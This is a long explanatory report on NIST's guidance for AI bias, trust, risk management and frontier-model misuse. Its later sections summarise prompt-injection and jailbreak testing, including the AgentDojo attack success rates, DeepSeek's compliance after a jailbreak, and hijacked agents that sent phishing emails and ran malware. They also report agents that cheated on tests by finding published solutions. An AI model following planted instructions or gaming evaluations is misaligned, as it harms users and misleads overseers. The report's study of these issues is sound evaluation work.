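The differences were avoidable. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, probably because their developers had trained them on more such faces, though Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes. A few one-to-many algorithms, including one from Idemia and a very accurate one from NEC, had no detectable differences in false positives.

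They admitted that NIST's own tests had given developers the wrong incentive, because companies competed mainly to reduce overall false negatives. They planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates across groups. NIST still runs the tests, called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation since 2023, and publishes error rates by group for individual algorithms. Buyers can therefore compare products for bias, which SP 1270 has not made possible for any kind of system.

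### What the laboratory leaves out

The face recognition test used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet, and most of its photographs met official quality standards. It also did not measure how people respond to the software's results. In police investigations, the threshold for a match is often set to zero, so every search returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for an officer to examine. A search for someone who is not in the database then always produces false candidates, whatever the person's race. Grother and colleagues write that demographic differences in the algorithm's false positives are immaterial in such cases, and that the human response matters instead.

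SP 1270 mostly covers what this test left out. For example, the police might use a flawless face recognition program only in Black neighbourhoods, and no test of the program would reveal the unfairness. But SP 1270 has no measurements of its own, and without NISTIR 8280 a city that bought a program would have had little idea how often it would confuse two people from the same group. The consequences of an error also depend on how the program is used. A false positive at a locked door lets in an intruder, while one in a search for people to deport could put the wrong person in detention.

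In a NIST report, Grother and colleagues complained that people cited studies of gender classification, in which software guesses someone's sex, as evidence about face recognition, which works differently. Two years later, another NIST report, SP 1270 by Schwartz and colleagues, still described gender identification as an application of "facial recognition technology".

### Language models as a problem of uncertainty

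SP 1270 has about two pages on large language models, which it treats partly as a problem of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A very large network has a huge number of parameter settings that fit its data about equally well but can behave differently on new inputs. More representative data reduces this uncertainty but cannot eliminate it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as inconsistent labels, and SP 1270 treats it as something a developer cannot reduce. According to the report, the distinction depends on context, because changing how a model represents its data can turn one kind into the other.

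According to Schwartz and colleagues, language models increase both kinds of uncertainty. Developers train them on large amounts of uncurated web text, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. Developers also store the parameters with fewer digits to fit the models into memory, and the rounding adds epistemic uncertainty. Choosing the text more carefully could help, but whoever chooses it might introduce their own biases.

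This account explains unpredictable behaviour better than it explains bias. If web text usually describes nurses as women, a model can learn the association with great confidence, and more text of the same kind will strengthen it. The model has correctly learned what people write, so the bias is not due to ignorance or randomness. It arises because what people write is a poor proxy for what is true or fair, which makes the case more like the hospital program that correctly predicted cost. Rounding seems a much less important cause, and SP 1270 does not show why it would favour one group over another.

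The report illustrates how hard such a bias is to diagnose. Some language software represents words as lists of numbers that people can add and subtract. If "doctor" minus "father" plus "mother" gives "nurse", the cause might be a stereotype about professions or the fact that "to nurse" also means to breastfeed.

### Measuring bias in free-form text

Schwartz and colleagues identified free-form text, audio and video as an unsolved problem for fairness metrics. The definitions above require a decision $D$ and an outcome $Y$, which a chatbot's letter of recommendation doesn't have. By 2025 and 2026, testers usually dealt with this by converting the text into something they could count.

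The simplest way to measure a model's bias is to have it make decisions. A tester can give it the same job application many times, changing only the applicant's name, and ask whether to arrange an interview. This produces selection rates, so the usual metrics apply. Changing the name is also a rough test of what SP 1270 calls counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. But names suggest age and social class as well as race and sex, so even a clear difference can be hard to interpret.

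In other tests, testers ask the model questions that the text does not answer. A story might mention a grandfather and his grandson outside a shop, and the question is which of them could not work his phone. The correct answer is that the story doesn't say, and the tester counts how often the model picks the grandfather. These tests are easy to repeat, but a model can learn to answer them correctly and still write stereotyped stories.

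Testers often use a second language model to judge longer text. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this when they measured political bias in their chatbots in late 2025. Suppose a tester requests 1,000 pairs of reference letters, changing only the candidate's sex within each pair, and the judge finds the man's letter stronger in 90 pairs and the woman's in 50. The tester also needs pairs in which both candidates have the same name, because a model that picks words at random will write two different letters even then. If one letter is noticeably stronger in 140 of those pairs too, the only sign of bias is the imbalance between 90 and 50 in the first set.

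The judge may share the biases of the model it assesses, so testers should compare a sample of its verdicts with people's. Its instructions also matter, because results can depend heavily on the scoring method, as they did in Young's study of written reasoning. A low reported rate of bias in a chatbot's writing therefore means little unless the company also publishes the prompts, the judge and the scoring rules.

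## How the reports fed the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's reports on attacks, explanation and bias drew on separate fields of research and had mostly different authors. NIST connected them by treating security, explainability and the control of bias as properties a system needs to be trustworthy. It revised its list of these properties several times before settling on the seven characteristics in the AI RMF of January 2023.

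### Five versions of one list

| Property | 2019 plan | Draft NISTIR 8332 (March 2021) | NISTIR 8312 (September 2021) | SP 1270 (March 2022) | AI RMF 1.0 (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy | Part of "valid and reliable" |
| Reliability | Reliability | Reliability | Reliability | Reliability | "Valid and reliable" |
| Robustness | Not listed | Not listed | Robustness | Robustness | Part of "valid and reliable" |
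| Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety | "Safe" |
| Security and resilience | Two separate items | Two separate items | "Security (resilience)" | "Security resilience" | "Secure and resilient" |
| Explainability | Explainability | Explainability | Explainability and interpretability | Explainability and interpretability | "Explainable and interpretable" |
| Accountability | Only in the longer of two lists | Accountability | Accountability | Not listed | "Accountable and transparent" |
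| Transparency | Not listed | Not listed | Transparency | Not listed | "Accountable and transparent" |
| Privacy | Discussed separately | Privacy | Privacy | Privacy | "Privacy-enhanced" |
| Bias and fairness | Objectivity | Objectivity | Mitigation of harmful bias; fairness | Harmful biases "mitigated or controlled" | "Fair with harmful bias managed" |

NIST's 2019 plan listed seven properties of trustworthy AI in its summary and eight in a box that added accountability. In *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Stanton and Jensen listed nine, citing the plan as their source and noting that privacy was a later addition.

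The biggest change came between March and September 2021. Phillips and colleagues dropped objectivity and added interpretability, robustness, transparency, fairness and the mitigation of harmful bias. All five additions match terms in the January 2021 law that required NIST to write the framework, so Congress is the most likely source. Stanton and Jensen published two months after that law passed but still used the 2019 vocabulary. They had probably written most of it earlier, since a file name left in the published version appears to contain the date 2 September 2020.

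The lists of properties in the bias report and the explanation report share their wording. Both begin "Working with the AI community, NIST has identified", and both describe the properties as ways to "cultivate trust". Schwartz and colleagues also list "security resilience", which is hard to understand without seeing "security (resilience)" in the earlier report. One team may have copied the other, or both may have used a common source, such as the NIST fact sheet that Phillips and colleagues cite. The later list leaves out fairness, transparency and accountability, which is odd for a report on bias.

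NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists the 2019 plan among the documents it builds on. The framework shortened the list of characteristics mainly by pairing them. Accuracy, previously a separate item, became part of "valid and reliable". That pairing is useful because a system can have one quality without the other. The hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was fairly reliable at predicting the cost of care, but it was not a valid measure of illness. "Valid" may also come from the law, since Congress had listed validation. Congress had listed ethics too, but it never became one of NIST's characteristics.

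### A formula for trust

The framework calls for organisations to balance the seven characteristics against each other (NIST, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, 2023) but gives no method for doing so. Stanton and Jensen had tried to quantify a user's version of this judgment. In their review of earlier research, they mention the psychologist Bonnie Muir, who pointed out that some people used automated banking machines and others did not, although the machines were the same.

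In their model, a user's trust in a system for a particular task is

$$T = U \times X \times P.$$

$U$ is the person's general readiness to trust AI, which may depend on things like personality, culture and experience. $X$ is how usable the system is, and $P$ is its technical trustworthiness as the user perceives it. Each is a number from 0 to 1, and $T$ represents the likelihood that the user will trust the system with the task. The last part is a sum over the nine characteristics:

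$$P = \sum_{c=1}^{9} p_c\, s_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{q_c}{\sum_i q_i}, \qquad s_c = \frac{m_c}{r}.$$

The user rates how much each characteristic matters for the task, from 1 to 10 ($q_c$). Dividing each rating by the sum of the ratings gives the characteristic's weight, or "pertinence" ($p_c$). Its "sufficiency" ($s_c$) is its measured value ($m_c$) divided by the task's risk ($r$), which is also rated from 1 to 10. Stanton and Jensen multiply the parts only for illustration, and they leave seven questions to later research, including how to rate risk.

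They applied the model to two examples with invented risk values: a doctor in a critical care unit who uses a diagnostic program (10) and a student who uses a music recommender (2).

| Characteristic | Importance to the doctor | Diagnostic program's value | Importance to the student | Music recommender's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
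| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |

The doctor's ratings add up to 65, so accuracy has a weight of 9/65, or 0.138. (The draft prints 0.12 because of an arithmetic error.) Its sufficiency is 0.9/10, or 0.09, so it contributes about 0.012 to the sum. The student's ratings add up to 44, so accuracy has a weight of 0.205. Its sufficiency is 0.45, so it contributes 0.092. The same 90% accuracy therefore adds more than seven times as much to the student's sum as to the doctor's. VentureBeat (2021) made a similar comparison when it wrote about the draft, saying that a program that chooses music need not be very precise, but 90% accuracy may be too low for diagnosing cancer.

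The draft does not add up the nine contributions. The totals are

$$P_{\text{doctor}} \approx 0.074, \qquad P_{\text{student}} \approx 0.288.$$

These totals show a problem with dividing by risk. If the diagnostic program scored 100% on all nine characteristics, $P$ would be only 0.1, and $T$ cannot be higher than $P$, so the doctor would have at most a 10% chance of trusting a perfect program. Yet the student perceives almost three times as much trustworthiness in a recommender that scores zero for objectivity, accountability and privacy. Comparing each value with a minimum that rises with the risk would have made more sense.

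Another problem with adding the contributions is that strengths can make up for the complete absence of something essential. The doctor gives accountability the highest possible rating because she has to take full responsibility for the diagnosis, but the program scores zero for it. Raising that score to 100% would increase $P$ only from 0.074 to 0.089, although a real doctor might refuse to use the program without accountability.

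### Why perceived trustworthiness is not enough

Stanton and Jensen knew that people can fail to trust a system that deserves it. It is more dangerous when they trust one that doesn't. A company could improve $X$ with a friendlier interface and raise $T$ without making the program any better, and if the program is bad, the added trust does harm.

The model is also poorly suited to detecting this. It is supposed to describe perceptions, but $m_c$ is the measured value of each characteristic, as if every user knew the test results and believed them. The formula cannot represent a doctor who thinks a program is 99% accurate when it is really 70% accurate. A more useful model would have separate terms for the real and perceived values, so that researchers could measure the gap.

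The draft's review of psychology contains a good argument against simply maximising trust. In one experiment, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Most guessed "add two" and tested only sequences that fitted their guess, so they often missed the real rule, which allowed any increasing numbers. People who were distrustful by temperament, or whom the researchers had primed to feel distrust, were more likely to test a sequence that broke their own rule. A doctor checking a diagnosis also needs to look for evidence against it. Yet Stanton and Jensen end by hoping that research on trust will help large parts of the population accept and use AI.

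They also define the user as "the human affected by the AI", which is wrong in their example, where the doctor uses the program but the patient may get the wrong treatment. The doctor gives privacy a rating of 2, her lowest, but the medical records belong to the patient. Later that year, the ACLU made a similar complaint about NIST's draft report on bias.

The draft's equation did not reappear in the framework. In the framework's executive summary, NIST expects risk management to "enhance trustworthiness, and in turn, cultivate public trust". Putting trustworthiness before public trust is a better order and leaves the framework less open to the objection, though it does not show that NIST accepted the objection.

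### Where the older concepts went

NIST divided risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible. Under "map", it works out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm. Under "measure", it tests the system, and under "manage", it decides what to do about the results. Governing applies to all of an organisation's risk management, while the other three can apply to one system at a particular stage. Each function has categories and subcategories, and the older concepts mostly appear in these or in the descriptions of the seven characteristics.

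Some of the framework's ideas clearly came from NIST's own reports, because the framework cites the report or repeats an unusual phrase from it. Other ideas also appear in the reports, but that is only weak evidence that the framework took them from there.

| Concept | Earlier report | AI RMF 1.0 | Evidence of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of bias | "Systemic, statistical, and human" | "Systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive" | Strong: it cites SP 1270 and repeats a sentence almost exactly |
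| Explanation and interpretation | The mechanism behind an output, and the output's meaning for a decision | The same distinction | Strong: it cites NISTIR 8312 and NISTIR 8367 and shares wording with the latter |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only within them | The organisation documents them, and the system can "fail safely" beyond them | Fairly strong: the phrase is distinctive |
| Attacks | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, membership inference | Much the same terms | Weak: the whole research field used them |

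The framework preserved NIST's work on bias better than its work on the other topics. Schwartz and colleagues had described their report, SP 1270, as one of a series connected with the framework, and they wrote that bias is "tightly associated with the concepts of transparency and fairness in society". The framework contains nearly the same sentence. It also adopts the report's central argument, describing AI systems in its executive summary as "inherently socio-technical". Its measurement tasks include evaluating fairness and bias, but it does not choose among the conflicting definitions of fairness, so companies can still pick a flattering one, as they could under SP 1270.

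The framework distinguishes between transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency is about "what happened", explainability is about "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability is about "why" it did and what the result means to the user. A refused loan applicant needs all three. She needs to know that software scored her application, how its formula combined her income, debt and missed payments, and that she could get the loan by reducing her debt.

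David Broniatowski defined interpretation partly by a system's "designed functional purpose", and the framework uses the same phrase in the plural. He defined an explanation as an accurate description of the mechanism, but the framework's definition requires only a "representation" of it. Under the framework, organisations should also suit their descriptions to the user's role, knowledge and skill. This is close to the "meaningful" principle of Phillips and colleagues, but the framework has no equivalent of their principle of explanation accuracy. That principle would have ruled out the lender's clear but false reply about the applicant's job, which the framework's definition of explainability does not rule out as plainly.

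The principle of knowledge limits changed in the framework. Phillips and colleagues had applied the requirement to the system itself, whereas the framework's "map" function requires the organisation to document the limits and explain how people will oversee the output. A bank could document the limits in a manual and still let its software score a farmer whose income it misreads. A safety task under "measure" is closer to the original principle because it requires evidence that the system can fail safely when used beyond its limits.

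The framework's security material plausibly came from the 2019 draft, but this is unproven. The framework mentions adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models and training data. An appendix also lists evasion, model extraction and membership inference as problems that existing guidance did not fully cover. Tabassi and colleagues had collected these terms from published surveys, so the framework's writers could have found them in many other places. The framework's passage on security refers readers to NIST's general guidance on cybersecurity and risk.

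The framework does cover accidents, which the draft left out. It defines resilience as the ability to withstand unexpected events or changes and return to normal, whether or not an attacker caused them. Security is a broader term that also covers preventing attacks. If the door camera in the SEI reviewers' example misses someone in a winter hat, that is a resilience problem under the framework, whether or not the person meant to evade it.

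### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to one technology or industry. NIST released the Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. On its *AI Risk Management Framework* project page, NIST presents the profile as a way to identify risks unique to generative AI and choose actions to manage them. The profile describes 12 risks and suggests about 200 actions, grouped under the framework's four functions.

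The profile's advice on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, has the clearest link to NIST's work on attacks. It lists prompt injection, adversarial examples, data poisoning, membership inference, model extraction and sponge examples as attacks to try. Most of these are in the 2019 draft, and the others are in the taxonomy NIST finished six months before the profile. Like that taxonomy, the profile divides prompt injection into direct and indirect forms. NIST changed these terms in 2025, so a company that follows both the profile and the newer taxonomy has to match the old terms to the new ones.

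The profile suggests explanation methods from the same families that Phillips and colleagues surveyed, including gradients, simplified imitations of the model, and counterfactual prompts, which change part of an input to see how the output changes. It does not say how to check that the explanations are true, which is a serious omission because some gradient-based methods had failed the sanity checks that Adebayo and colleagues published six years earlier.

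The profile does better on bias and human judgment. One of its 12 risks is harmful bias and "homogenization", in which many systems produce similar output, perhaps because they share a model or training data. Another covers how people and AI work together, including automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Schwartz and colleagues had raised the same concern about recruiters and doctors. The profile also lists "confabulation", or confident false statements, which most people call hallucination. A system that followed NIST's principle of knowledge limits would make fewer such statements, but that resemblance alone is not evidence that the profile drew on the principle.

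President Joe Biden had ordered NIST to write the profile in October 2023. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but NIST kept the profile on its website.

### The instruction to remove subjects

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF and, as NIST summarized it, "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Its reasons were that government policy should not interfere with free speech, and that AI systems bought by federal agencies should reflect the truth instead of "social engineering agendas".

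This argument has some merit. Agencies can write NIST's framework into contracts, and a company that wants those contracts might then restrict lawful speech because officials regard it as misinformation. People also disagree about whether an employer should seek a more diverse workforce, and measurement can't settle that question.

But the instruction covers technical problems as well as political ones. The hospital program underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted costs, and an engineer has to compare racial groups to find that fault. A chatbot that invents a drug dosage is spreading misinformation, regardless of anyone's views on free speech. If NIST removed these subjects entirely, companies would have less guidance on finding errors that people of any political view would want them to fix.

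The effect depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. The framework's executive summary does not name misinformation, diversity or climate change, but it refers to "inequitable" outcomes and harm to "the planet". The clearest target is Govern 3, a category in the framework's core where NIST asks organisations to give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". NIST could delete that category without changing the tests for bias. But the framework would lose some useful advice, because NIST also recommends there that teams include a mix of disciplines and expertise, which helps when a program's flaw is medical or legal and its developers are all engineers.

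A broad reading of the instruction would cover "fair with harmful bias managed", one of the framework's seven characteristics. Acting on that reading would conflict with the law that created the framework, which requires definitions for fairness and bias and which the White House cannot repeal. The profile is a harder case than the framework because its risks include environmental impacts and "information integrity", which covers misinformation. However, NIST's summary of the instruction mentions only version 1.0 of the framework.

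By early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan, NIST had not released a revised framework and said only that a new version was in progress. Govern 3 was still on its website in July 2026. *AI Research* (2020), NIST's web page on harmful bias, was last updated in February 2025 and still presented SP 1270 as a first step towards managing such bias. NIST did continue to extend the framework, publishing a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

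The delay is not surprising, because NIST based version 1.0 on a request for information, three workshops, a concept paper and two public drafts, and the revision has to satisfy the White House without losing the companies that already use the framework. But the delay also means organisations have spent more than a year using a document whose treatment of bias may change.

### From AI to "super intelligence"

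A second instruction about vocabulary took effect much faster. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's duty to maintain the framework therefore still refers to artificial intelligence.

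NIST's main web page on the subject, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. The agency last modified it on 30 September, the day after the order. The page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. NIST's centre for evaluating advanced models became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, used in an October press release.

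Trump said in early December that the new term was "much more accurate". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still say AI, and that "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the government's term more aspirational than accurate.

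The new term's main fault for risk management is that an agency following the order has to use the same words for a program that sorts job applications and a system that could outthink its operators, although the two need very different controls. The term also makes NIST's documents harder to search and to compare with foreign standards, which still refer to AI.

NIST has already applied the change to its work on attacks. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the March 2025 taxonomy, with a new number, SP 2400-102e2026, and "SI" in place of "AI". The draft focuses on attacks against agents, which the 2025 edition covered only briefly, and indexes them separately. Comments are open until 18 December 2026.

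## What reached the guidance for frontier AI

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to both the Generative AI Profile and a new office inside NIST, the US AI Safety Institute. The institute worked on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. NIST's early reports had covered problems such as whether a lender's software treats an applicant properly, while the institute was more concerned with risks such as a chatbot helping someone build a chemical weapon.

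A wiki timeline of the institute dates its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on access to their models to 29 August 2024. It published its first joint evaluation with its British counterpart that November, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 3 June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and "safety" disappeared from its name. (It has been CAISSI since the government's switch to "super intelligence".)

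The mission of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had narrowed too. According to its web page, the office limits its national-security testing to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also evaluates foreign models, looks for backdoors in them, and opposes what it considers unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. In a March slide presentation, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas: adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list includes security but not explanation or bias.

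An executive decision created the office, so a later administration could reorganise it again. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would establish the office in law.

### The guidance on misuse

The institute's main guidance for developers is NIST AI 800-1. The institute released a first draft in July 2024 and a second, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025. Five days later, President Trump revoked the executive order that the second draft relied on for its definitions. NIST still took comments on the draft until 15 March.

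A "dual-use foundation model" has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The definition's examples are making weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to build, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. According to a Federal Register notice, the second draft added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. There is no appendix on evading human control, and the guidance as a whole is about people who misuse a model.

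The guidance for frontier AI excludes accidents, as the 2019 taxonomy of attacks did, but the exclusion is no easier to maintain. The guidance's appendix on chemical and biological risks suggests that companies might also assess unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise.

NIST sets seven objectives for developers: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, monitor use afterwards, and disclose what they have done. The work starts before training, when the developer writes "threat profiles". A profile of a criminal group that wants to extort money from hospitals would describe the group, the harm, the chain of tasks (finding a flaw in the hospital's software, writing code to exploit it, getting in undetected, collecting the ransom) and how much a model would help with each. Because the planned model does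 not exist yet, the developer estimates its abilities from "proxy models", which are similar models already in use.

The developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The 2019 taxonomy had left out the estimate of likelihood. NIST again refers developers to SP 800-30, its guide to risk assessment.

Under the draft, only the risk that a model adds, its "marginal" risk, counts. If criminals can already buy a tool that works as well, the model adds little. This is a fair way to judge one product, but when every developer measures against the models already on sale, a series of small steps can add up to a large increase in risk for which no single release is responsible. The draft does not address this weakness.

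When the remaining risk is too high, a developer should consider changing or delaying the deployment. In severe cases, it may be appropriate to delay developing the model. NIST also recommends a "margin of safety", because criminals may keep learning after release. But the developer compares the risk with its own tolerance, so the guidance, like SP 1270, has no rule for when not to deploy a system.

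Industry asked for flexibility and largely got it. SIIA, a trade group for software companies, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" if nobody yet knew how to carry them out. In the second draft, NIST acknowledges that some objectives may not be fully achievable with current science. The AI Alliance wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Outside industry, the Center for AI Policy, in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), praised the added guidance for other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores.

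### How to measure help for a criminal

Testers can't ask a volunteer to make a nerve agent, so they have to use substitutes. NIST describes five, ranging from a near copy of the misuse task to a task that is merely easier. One of them, testing a single step, has a simple logic. If an attack needs several steps, then

$$P(\text{all steps succeed}) \le \min_i P(\text{step } i \text{ succeeds}).$$

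If novices using a model complete the hardest laboratory step in 2 of 100 attempts, at most about 2% of full attempts can succeed, however good the model is at everything else. A 95% success rate on an easy step is almost no evidence that full attempts would succeed. Tests like this are therefore better for ruling out a risk than for establishing one.

A reassuring result depends on how hard the evaluators tried to make the model succeed. A criminal may have months to retry the hard step, or may get better answers by retraining the model. NIST tells evaluators to get the best performance they can by adjusting prompts, adding software tools and fine-tuning, and to allow for any advantage the criminal still has.

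The most direct measure is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{with the model}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{existing tools only}).$$

Suppose 40 novices try a harmless laboratory procedure using only a search engine and 4 succeed, while 10 of another 40 succeed with a chatbot's help. The uplift is 15 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31, so the chatbot may have been no help. Groups four times as large would narrow the interval to between 7 and 23. Laboratory studies are slow and expensive, which is largely why question-and-answer tests are appealing. On 24 November 2026, NIST released a draft on this kind of study, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with comments open until 22 February.

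Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, developed the DualChem test with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a measure of uplift in chemistry. The test has 600 expert-written questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were typically about 50% accurate, and the best was about 67% accurate. Models often identified a question's dangerous use and answered it anyway. Scale's research lead had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

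That finding about safeguards is useful, but it measures uplift only indirectly because no novice took part. A model's correct answer helps only a person who can follow it, and that person might have found the answer elsewhere. Under NIST's guidance, when a task cannot be divided neatly between a person and a model, testing them together is the only directly meaningful measure.

### What CAISI has published about models

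CAISI's method is clearest in its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks covering performance, cost, security and censorship.

| Test | DeepSeek | American reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Following malicious instructions planted in an agent's task | 12 times as likely, on average (R1-0528) | Baseline |
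| Complying with openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |

In simulated environments, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. The first test in the table covers what NIST's attack taxonomy calls indirect prompt injection, and the second covers a direct prompting attack, so by 2025 NIST was measuring types of attack that it had previously only defined. The jailbreak figures come from one widely known technique, so they are good evidence that DeepSeek's model lacked a standard protection but weaker evidence that the American models would resist a determined attacker.

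CAISI has kept testing Chinese models. In April 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose parameters anyone can download (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). According to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, but it trailed the leading American models by about eight months on an aggregate measure of capability. That estimate depends on which tests go into the aggregate, and it doesn't measure security. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

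These comparisons deserve some caution because CAISI's mission includes ensuring American dominance of international standards for the technology. That doesn't make its numbers wrong, but it makes it more important for CAISI to publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

The institute's best-known experiment on agents dates from January 2025. Its researchers used AgentDojo, the academic test of indirect prompt injection described earlier, on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. New attacks, which red-teamers at the UK institute helped develop, raised that to 81%. When the researchers repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, so testing each attack only once considerably understated the risk. The agent must have resisted some attacks consistently, because 25 independent attempts with a 57%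 chance each would almost always produce at least one success.

A post on CAISI's research blog describes how agents can also spoil a test by cheating. An agent that finds the published solution to a security puzzle scores the same as one that solves it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, that is meant to make tests of language models and agents more valid, transparent and reproducible. CAISI also founded an international network of government bodies, which has published a list of agreed practices and open questions about such tests.

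Other parts of this work are closer to NIST's earlier practice. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST will grade models on exclusive data, much as the Text Retrieval Conference did for search software. Secrecy matters more now because a model's training data may include any public test. NIST also lists an agreement to support the General Services Administration's testing of AI at the point of purchase, where voluntary guidance can become binding.

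### What happened to each concept

NIST AI 800-1 draws openly on the AI RMF and on NIST's guides to ordinary computer security. It adopts the AI RMF's definition of risk. Its seven objectives do not name the 2019 taxonomy, the report on explanation or the report on bias, so the verdicts below rest mostly on wording and on what the guidance recommends that developers do.

| Older concept | Verdict | Main evidence |
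|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Carried over, traceable | Still a branch of NIST's attack taxonomy in the November 2026 draft |
| Attacker's goals | Carried over, altered | Also a branch of the taxonomy; in NIST AI 800-1, part of a wider threat profile |
| Explanation accuracy | Dropped | No objective asks for an explanation of a model's output |
| Knowledge limits | Parallel only | Developers, not models, have to recognise uncertainty |
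| Three categories of bias | Dropped | Discriminatory output appears only as an example of what red teams may find |
| Construct validity | Parallel only | Advice on how closely a test resembles real misuse, in different words |
| Weakness of human oversight | Dropped | Human review recommended, with no account of how reviewers fail |
| Continuous testing | Carried over, altered | Testing at every stage, now for dangerous capabilities |

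The description of the attacker is the best-preserved part of the 2019 taxonomy. In the November 2026 draft, Oprea, Vassilev and their co-authors still arrange attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST presents this draft as a continuation of the series that replaced the 2019 taxonomy. The goals category is a change, because Tabassi and colleagues had classified consequences instead.

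NIST AI 800-1 replaces the earlier black-box, gray-box and white-box categories with a range of access to a model, from sending queries to holding its parameters. Under this guidance, developers should find the lowest level of access at which a red team succeeds. This is more useful than the three categories when a company is deciding whether to publish its model's parameters, because it shows what attackers would gain from publication.

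Explanation accuracy did not carry over into the guidance for frontier AI. The guidance recommends that companies explain their own decisions about risk, but not that they check whether a model's account of its output is true. It mentions chain of thought only as a scratchpad for mathematics. The omission makes some sense for misuse, since a criminal who wants working malware does not care why the model wrote it, but less sense for companies that monitor agents by reading their chains of thought.

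Under the knowledge limits principle that Phillips and colleagues proposed, a system stops when it is likely to be wrong. This differs from a safeguard against misuse, which has to stop a model when it is likely to be right, because a correct recipe for a toxin is more dangerous than a wrong one. The principle is closer to the margin of safety that developers leave for what they could not learn from their tests.

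NIST AI 800-1 does not cover Schwartz and colleagues' three categories of bias, and it refers readers to the AI RMF and similar guidance for risks outside its scope. The draft does contain an idea similar to their broader argument that software cannot be judged apart from its setting. It says misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone", since they also depend on criminals' resources and society's defences. But this idea is so common in security that its appearance in the draft does not prove it came from SP 1270.

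Construct validity is a similar case. NIST's newer guidance warns that good performance on one task may not predict performance on a seemingly related one, and that alarming results from inexpensive tests may not recur in realistic ones. SP 1270 made the same point about "hireability", but the newer guidance is far more practical, with examples of tests and the conclusions each can support.

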